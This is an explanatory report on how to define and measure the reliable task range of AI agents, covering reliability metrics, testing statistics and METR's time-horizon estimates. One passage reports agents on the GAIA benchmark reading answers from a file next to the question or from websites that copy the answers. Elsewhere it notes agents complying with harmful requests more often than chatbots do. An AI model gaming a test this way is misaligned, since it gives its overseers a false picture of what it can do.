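# The capability envelope of AI agents: which tasks an agent can do reliably, and how training changes them

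## What a capability envelope is

The capability envelope of an AI agent is the set of tasks it completes reliably under stated conditions. An agent here is a language model together with the software, tools and budget that let it act over many steps. For example, an agent can open a spreadsheet, change it and email the result, rather than just answer a question about it as a chatbot would.

Suppose an agent in a small firm's accounts office can read the shared mailbox, edit the ledger and search the web. Every day it copies figures from emailed invoices into the ledger, making a mistake about once in a hundred times. Once a month someone asks it to reconcile the staff's expense claims with the card statements. It gets this right about seven times in ten; the other times, it matches a taxi fare to the wrong trip or loses a refund. It can never trace an old payment recorded only on paper in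 a filing cabinet, because it can't open the cabinet.

The invoice copying is clearly inside this agent's envelope and the paper trail is clearly outside it. Whether the expense claims are inside depends on how much failure the firm will tolerate, which the definition includes as a variable.

### The definition

Write p(t, conditions) for the probability that the agent completes task t under the stated conditions. Write θ for the reliability threshold, the success rate that someone has decided a task must reach. Then:

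envelope(θ) = { t : p(t, conditions) ≥ θ }

An agent's capability envelope is the set of tasks it completes with a success rate of at least θ. The office agent's envelope includes invoice copying but not expense claims when θ is 95%, and includes both when θ is 60%, though the agent itself hasn't changed. Whoever bears the consequences of a mistake sets the threshold, so "the agent can do expense claims" is neither true nor false until someone has set one.

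A task, t, is a kind of job rather than a single job, and it matters how narrowly each kind is defined. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, its pass rate, its floor (the share of tasks it solves every time) and its ceiling (the share it solves at least once) are all 90%. If it solves each of those nine on only some attempts, the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor drops to zero.

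The office agent's 70% success rate on expense claims could come from either of two patterns. The agent may always succeed in months with only domestic travel and always fail in months with foreign currencies, in which case the firm can split the task in two and include the domestic half in the envelope. Or it may fail on any month in any run, in which case describing the task more precisely won't help.

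The success rate, p, is a probability because the same agent can do the same job differently each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists inconsistent outputs on identical inputs among the current shortcomings of general-purpose AI systems. Measuring p also requires an agreed check for success, and people disagree about how much that check should include. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as reliably capable only if every action it took to reach the result was permissible, so a correct report built on files the agent had no right to open counts as a failure. A company could reasonably demand this, but the definition merges what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. We need to keep these separate so that we can describe an agent as able to do something it isn't allowed to do.

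*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability as the probability of success on a task when the experimenter has fixed the state of its prerequisites, the smaller results on which the task builds. The experimenter can leave the model to work these out, give it correct ones, or give it corrupted ones. For example, an office agent that needs exchange rates might look them up itself, find the correct rates in a folder, or find last year's rates there labeled as this year's. The same task then has three success rates, and whether it is in the envelope may well depend on which condition is tested.

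### Whose envelope it is

Both p and the envelope are properties of the whole agent in its setting, not just of the language model. The agent also includes a scaffold, the software that runs the model's loop, gives it tools and manages its memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. If the office agent gets a document scanner and a colleague to feed it, the paper trail may well move into the envelope even though the model is unchanged. If its budget is cut so that it has to stop after ten steps, p for the expense claims may drop to zero.

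Some evidence supports this. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* compared 13 models in a baseline environment and in altered versions of it. In one altered version, all 13 models failed some tasks that they had been able to solve, and five also became less consistent on the tasks they could still solve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which models complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots. That finding concerns willingness more than success, but it also suggests that behaviour observed in one setup doesn't automatically carry over to another. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a design study of factory automation, found that its agents' behaviour was sensitive to both the choice of model and the prompts.

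*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, Anthropic's emphasizes a model that directs its own process and tool use, and researchers apply the label to anything from a system that calls one tool to a system that pursues a goal over many steps. So a claim such as "agents can do bookkeeping" leaves out most of the information needed to check it.

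Nobody can yet read p directly from an agent's internals either, so people infer it from behaviour. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) describes a method that runs an agent in chosen starting states and records where it fails. In a simple case, if a vehicle moves when its battery has charge, and fails to move when the only difference is an empty battery, the method identifies charge as a precondition of moving. An office agent has far more possible preconditions, and nobody has a list of them, but the inference works the same way.

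One success is enough to show that a task is possible, but it takes many to make a case that the task is reliable, and no number of failures quite proves that it is impossible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning, quantifies the last point. If a model fails 128 times out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). The study sorts tasks into a "null set", where success is negligibly likely, a "feasible set", where the success probability clears some margin above zero, and an unstable middle. The feasible set has the same form as the envelope, but its margin only has to rule out lucky guesses, whereas the envelope's threshold θ has to satisfy somebody who will rely on the work.

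### Aircraft and cars

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that its design can handle. A common diagram of it plots airspeed against load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight. The wings stall if the aircraft flies too slowly, and they may break if it pulls up too hard at high speed. Physics and the manufacturer's design choices determine where the boundary can lie. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Flight maneuvering envelope* (2002), requires the manufacturer to make the structure strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and inside the boundary, and to use the same envelope when working out the aircraft's operating limits.

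Pilots and engineers use the term loosely. During a test programme, "the envelope" often means only the part of the design range that test pilots have already flown. On modern airliners, software called envelope protection keeps the pilot's commands inside set limits. The same word can therefore refer to what an aircraft can do, what someone has shown it can do, or what its controls will let it do, and the term is ambiguous in the same way when applied to AI.

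The metaphor fails in an important way, because office tasks don't lie along a scale as speed and load do. An engineer who knows how a wing behaves at two loads can estimate how it behaves at loads in between. But an agent that can reconcile a hundred-line statement and draft a contract may still fail at a task that seems, to a person, to fall halfway between them.

The other source of the idea is the operational design domain, a term from vehicle automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions for which a driving system or feature is specifically designed, including restrictions of place, weather and time of day. The entry *operational design domain* in an international vocabulary for transport systems gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic,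 in fair weather, with good lane markings. Only a car with full (level 5) automation has no such limits, and *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for specifying these domains, treats its domain as unlimited.

Developers and manufacturers define the domain themselves, according to Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD*. But the University of York's safety guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, requires the developer to demonstrate that the vehicle is safe within the declared conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the demonstration fails, the developer may have to narrow the conditions. Even a narrow domain is hard to cover with tests because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, nobody can enumerate every driving situation.

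A capability envelope is similar to a design domain, but in terms of p(t, conditions), the envelope is a set of tasks and the domain is a set of conditions. A car's task is always to drive, and its design domain lists the conditions in which it may do so. An office agent's conditions may hardly change from week to week, while its tasks keep varying. A manufacturer chooses a car's design domain, whereas an agent's owner chooses only θ and the set-up, and then has to find out where the envelope lies.

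*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the design domain from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf objected that auditors assess a model's general properties without asking what it will be used for, which makes the assessment intractable for a general-purpose model. Aviation authorities, she notes, approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying "vehicles" in general. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. The argument applies well to agents, but it is about harm, and an agent can fail at a task without harming anyone.

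### Able and allowed

No single paper coined "capability envelope" for AI agents, and people use the phrase and its variants in two senses.

"Envelope" can mean what an agent can do reliably or what it is allowed to do. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) uses the first sense when it contrasts brilliant but erratic systems with modest ones that are dependable inside a narrow envelope. The personal blog post *Capability Envelopes* uses the second, defining the envelope as an explicit boundary around what an agent may read, write, execute and escalate without a human. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, also uses the second sense with its "least-privilege permission envelope", and the "reliability envelope" of Tripathi and colleagues is essentially a set of rules about authority. The two blog posts show that engineers can agree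 that an agent "needs a well-defined envelope" and then build entirely different things, though two posts can't settle which usage is correct.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "capability". In ordinary English it means an ability, but people who connect agents to software may use it to mean a discrete operation that an agent can invoke over a protocol, as Pelov (2026) does in a draft for internet engineers. In that sense, an agent can have the capability "issue refund" and still get most refunds wrong.

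It is clearer to use "capability envelope" for what an agent can do and "permission boundary" for what it is allowed to do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation for agents that act in the physical world in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They treat the operational design domain as a certified subset of the possible states of the world. Inside it, they define an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a maximum stretch of work before a checkpoint.

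Their running example shows an agent that is able but not allowed. A caregiver tells a service robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the safety system blocks that part of the plan. Nothing suggests that the robot would have had any trouble rolling into Room 15. (It may still use the badly lit corridor to Room 12, below a set speed.)

The office agent is allowed to process expense claims but is not able to do so reliably, at least at a threshold of 95%. It has permission to open the statement, edit the rows and save the file, but the result is wrong three times in ten. A permission system won't catch these errors, because the agent has done nothing forbidden. *Capability Envelopes* recommends letting web searches, local file conversions and first drafts run without review. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it sorts actions by how much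 harm they could do and doesn't address how often the agent gets them right. The firm misses out on some labour savings when it forbids a task the agent is able to do, whereas allowing a task the agent is not able to do can put errors into the accounts for months before anyone notices.

### Four sets

Ability and permission are two of four sets that people commonly run together. The other two are the agent's reach and its tested region.

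An agent's reach is the set of tasks that it solves at least once in many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) works with something very close to this under the name "capability", and counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of success on one attempt is above a tiny threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

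1 − (1 − p)^k

so a task with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. That is useful if somebody can cheaply recognise the good attempt among the 49 or so others. It is close to useless for a ledger that the agent edits once.

The tested region is the set of tasks for which someone has gathered enough evidence to say they lie inside the envelope. How much evidence is enough is a statistical question that depends on θ. The tested region can be much smaller than the envelope, because testing takes work and most tasks are never tested.

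Here is the office agent again, with a threshold of 95%, three new tasks and success rates that are simply stipulations.

| Task | Success rate | In reach | In envelope | In tested region | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy invoice figures into the ledger | 99% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay an approved invoice | 99% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Translate suppliers' letters from Portuguese | 97% | yes | yes | no | yes |
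| Reconcile expense claims | 70% | yes | no | no | yes |
| Delete duplicate supplier records | 60% | yes | no | no | no |
| Trace a payment recorded only on paper | 0% | no | no | no | yes |

The envelope lies inside the reach, because an agent that nearly always succeeds at a task will succeed at least once in many attempts. The tested region lies inside the envelope as long as the evidence is sound and still describes the agent in use. The permission boundary can exclude tasks that are inside all three regions and include tasks that are outside them. The firm has forbidden a payment task that the agent does almost perfectly, as tests on dummy accounts have shown, and has permitted a search that the agent can't do at all.

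In practice, a manager doesn't have the success-rate column, and has the envelope column only for tasks that have been tested. The Portuguese letters and the expense claims are the same in the remaining columns. Both are within reach and allowed, and neither has been tested. A manager who has seen the agent do each of them successfully once has no grounds for treating them differently, although only one is safe to hand over at this threshold.

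Reviews of real systems suggest a wide gap between showing an ability and testing it. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 families of studies on AI agents for traffic and transport. It separately assessed what each system could do, the setting in which its developers had tested it, and what authority it had to act. Fourteen families reached the top of the capability scale. Thirteen of these had got no further than responsive simulation or virtual operation, one had been through a controlled real-world trial, and none had evidence from sustained routine use. The capability scale rates the functions a system has demonstrated, not its success rate, so even these fourteen may have narrow envelopes. Sabir and colleagues would leave low-level control, safety fallback and final authority with independently verifiable specialist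 systems or accountable people.

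## What counts as reliable

Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same hundred kinds of office task, and both succeed 90% of the time on average. The first agent completes ninety of the tasks on every attempt and never completes the other ten. The second completes each task nine times in ten, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will fail.

Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 90% across a hundred tasks. The patchy agent always succeeds at ninety tasks and always fails at the other ten, while the erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time at every task. At a reliability threshold of 99%, the patchy agent's capability envelope contains ninety tasks and the erratic agent's contains none. At a threshold of 90%, the patchy agent's envelope still contains ninety, but the erratic agent's contains all hundred. The average therefore doesn't determine which agent has the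 larger envelope. Once a firm has found the ten tasks the patchy agent can't do, it can give those to a person and let the agent do the rest unchecked. With the erratic agent, it has to check all the work or accept a mistake in about one job in ten.

### At least one success, or no failures

Two measures with confusingly similar names help to tell these agents apart. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as for reach, and

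pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task on all k attempts. If an agent has a 90% success rate on a task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Evaluators score a whole benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by calculating pass^k for each task and averaging the results.

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Erratic | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |

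pass@k measures an agent's reach. pass^k suits an airline that gets the same request from eight customers and has to treat all of them correctly.

Pass^k is still an average over tasks, so a low value doesn't show what caused it. An agent that always completes 43 of the hundred tasks and never completes the other 57 also has a pass^8 of 43%, yet its envelope at 99% contains 43 tasks rather than none. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, addresses this by dividing pass^k by the success rate on a single attempt. For eight attempts, the ratio is 1 for both the patchy agent and the 43-task agent, and about 0.48 for the erratic one.

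Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass^k from repeated runs. *CAST* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, estimates it from n independent trials of a task, of which c succeed. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no failure, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). With six successes in eight trials, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, about 54%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate gives 56%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

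The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, and has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. At the end, the evaluation compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, and 50 airline tasks, such as rebookings and refunds. In 2024, even strong agents such as those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, and some of the original answer keys turned out to be wrong.

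### Four dimensions of reliability

pass^k registers only whether attempts succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing treat reliability, and built a broader set of measures from what those industries have in common.

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't think this definition transfers to agents yet. Engineers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure when, for example, an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Agents also don't face a fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate, and the software and data around them keep changing. The researchers therefore propose twelve computable measures,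 grouped into four dimensions, as a working substitute.

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task end the same way on every run? | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive faults, reformatted data and rephrased instructions? | accuracy under disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
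| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations) |

The consistency formula in the table is for outcomes. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The consistency dimension also covers how much the agent's sequence of actions and its use of time, money and computing vary from run to run. The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

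The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and a subset of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with verified answers. Each agent ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in output, to zero. Any differences between those runs therefore came from other sources, such as how servers batch and round their calculations.

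Further runs introduced disturbances. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, using the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. A fault injector made tool calls time out or return errors, and another program renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and flagged rule violations.

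### What the Princeton study found

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

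Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show where the gains were on the verified airline tasks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
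| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. This comparison is fairer than it looks because the consistency formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent with 20.5% accuracy has as much room to be inconsistent as one with 79.5%. The overall score rose by 0.19, of which roughly 0.16 came from predictability and 0.03 from consistency. Robustness contributed nothing because Claude 3 Haiku already scored near the maximum on it.

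On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. An agent would score 0.84 if three quarters of its tasks ended the same way in all five runs and the rest split four to one. Using five runs slightly overstates consistency, because a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than zero.

These figures replace lower ones from an early draft of the study. The draft used a formula that overstated the variation between runs, so any task without a unanimous result scored zero. Four readers independently noticed the error. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's blog post about the draft, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is based on the old formula.

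Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

Most agents coped well with faults and reformatted data. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed. The test was fairly gentle, though. The injector disturbed 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each of them up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls gave the agent an error to handle. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover a small part of what an agent meets in real use.

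Rephrasing the instructions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, where a few valid sequences of tool calls lead to the goal however the instructions are worded. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search and base every later step on it.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which can change independently. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The calibration score groups runs by stated confidence, takes the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate, and subtracts the weighted average gap from 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, an average gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 67 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Discrimination is how well the confidence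 score separates successes from failures. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its user knows how many failures to expect but not which tasks will fail, so the agent's confidence can't be used to decide which tasks it should hand back.

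Recent models are clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's, though the paper's appendix describes all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench, which seems harsh for GPT-5.5. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, while the least accurate (12.9%) had 0.73.

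Recent models also broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku got through only 36% of its τ-bench runs without a violation, while GPT-5.5 got through 94%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Reliable at failing

In the GAIA results, the most and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. The least accurate agent scores this high because it repeatedly fails the same questions. This limits what the results can show about agents' capability envelopes.

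Rabanser and colleagues deliberately built their measures so that a gain in accuracy wouldn't automatically count as a gain in reliability, because they want to know whether an agent behaves the same way each time. A task belongs to the capability envelope, however, only if the agent succeeds at it. If an update takes a task from no successes in five runs to five in five, outcome consistency doesn't change, although the task may have just entered the envelope. "Small improvements in reliability" are therefore compatible with large growth in the set of tasks an agent can do dependably. The study does show that the newer agents still succeed only sometimes on many tasks, and a high threshold would exclude all of those from the envelope.

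The study has other limits, most of which its authors list. Its two benchmarks are a narrow sample of work, and the τ-bench subset has only 26 tasks. Each benchmark used one scaffold, and a different scaffold could produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of measures and their weights is partly subjective, although the researchers fixed the list before running the experiments. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

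Reliability is worth measuring separately while agents still make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can need quite different handling, as the patchy and erratic agents do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones get easy.

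A more moderate version of the objection is that users may be able to live with an agent that is right 99% of the time, even if its errors are completely unpredictable. The blog post replies that autonomous work with high stakes needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue, and it expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. It acknowledges that a straight line through its early data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but it rejects that projection, predicting that the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

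The objection is right that higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency. If an erratic agent succeeds 99% of the time on every task, all its tasks are inside its envelope at a threshold of 99%. At 99.9%, none are, while a patchy agent with the same average keeps 99 tasks in a hundred. Whether accuracy is enough therefore depends on the threshold, and it may be enough for a low-stakes user years before it is enough for a bank. The paper's figures of 99.9% and 99.999% are judgements rather than experimental results.

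### How much testing a claim needs

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on the threshold.

Suppose an agent copies n invoices into a ledger without a mistake. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

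(1 − f)^n = 0.05

For small f, the natural logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So nf ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The same calculation, with success and failure swapped, gave the earlier upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate after 128 failures.

| Success rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
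|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

These numbers apply only if no trial fails. With one failure, a claim of 99% needs about 475 trials, and with two it needs about 630. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% fails a tenth as often as a 99% standard allows, but it gets through 300 trials without a failure only about 74% of the time. A firm that rejects any agent that fails even once in 300 trials will therefore turn away about a quarter of such agents.

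Five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, are enough to show that agents vary, but far too few to place a particular task inside a strict envelope. If an agent succeeds in all five runs, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that task is above 55%.

### When the trials mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the work the agent will do. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 invoices, each run ten times. If the agent is erratic, the tester learns nearly as much from repeating an invoice as from trying a new one. If it is patchy, an agent that succeeds on an invoice once will succeed on it all ten times, so the tester has learned about only 30 invoices, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% rather than 1%.

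Most agents are somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten runs per invoice and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. Three hundred different invoices may not be independent either, if they come from three suppliers who each use one layout.

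Correlated errors also make one agent less useful as a check on another. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%, but two copies of the same patchy agent miss the same errors, so together they still miss 10%. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they therefore warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities.

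Running more trials doesn't correct for wrong answer keys. If 2% of a test's keys wrongly reject correct work, a perfect agent scores 98%, and more runs can't support a claim of 99%. Errors like this are common. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks reports that 24 of the 50 have known problems, such as incorrect keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. The later versions that *SEATauBench* uses contain corrections to the retail tasks as well, so the low scores of 2024 partly reflect flaws in the test.

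Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set of airline tasks with their results on the 26 verified ones, and every agent was more accurate on the verified set. Calibration was also better, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, as one would expect if a faulty key rejects the same correct answer on every run.

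Tests can also overstate an agent's ability. The Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file stored next to the question, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers blocked both routes before the final runs. They also found that a missing software component had made their agents fail every task with an Excel file.

An Excel failure of that sort or a wrong answer key makes the same tasks fail on every run, whatever the agent does, so either can look just like the patchy agent's inability. Before a firm concludes that a task is outside an agent's envelope, someone should check that the answer key is right and that the agent could open the file.

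## Task length as a measure of the boundary

Showing that an agent succeeds at one kind of task at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and an office has far more kinds of task than anyone will test that way. It would help to predict an agent's chance of success from some property of the task before running any trials. The best-known candidate is length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

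METR, a research non-profit, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Task length predicts a good deal about whether an agent will succeed, at least in software, but other things matter too. If only length mattered, the envelope at a threshold of 80% would contain every task shorter than the agent's 80% horizon and nothing longer, so a single number would describe the whole boundary.

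### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, broadly from software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Each task comes with instructions and an automatic check of the result. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, while the previous suite of 170 tasks had only 14 (METR, 2026).

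*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the rest of METR's procedure. Software engineers are timed on each task, typically over about four attempts per task, with the same instructions and check as the agents. METR excludes the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of 10 and 40 minutes average to 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

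Each agent then attempts the tasks repeatedly without human help. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which predicts the probability of success from the human time:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is a length of time, not a task as it was earlier. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. For a given β, a more capable agent has a higher α. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds by e^(−β), so β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that they don't dominate the fit.

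Setting p to a chosen success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

h(q) = 2^[ (α − log( q / (1 − q) )) / β ]

At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

The curve gives the average success rate over all tasks of a given length. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might always complete the same half of the two-hour tasks and fail the rest, or it might have an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that success depends more on the particular task than the curve implies. In 83% of cases, an agent either succeeded on all its runs at a task or failed on all of them. If runs were independent and the curve gave the right success rate for every task, this would happen in only about 60% of cases.

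Some of those unanimous cases are presumably tasks that were far too easy or far too hard for the agent, and behaviour near the boundary can be less consistent. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a member of METR's staff, covers 19 tasks that take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten only some of the time. Any strict definition of the envelope would exclude those ten.

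### How fast the horizon is growing

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The method doesn't force this growth to be exponential, because METR fits each agent's curve without using its release date and adds the dates only when plotting the results.

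The original paper, by a METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, using the larger suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the full series but 89 days since 2024. The starting date therefore matters more than most of the statistical refinements critics have proposed. Over two years, the horizon would grow 13-fold if it doubled every 196 days and nearly 300-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

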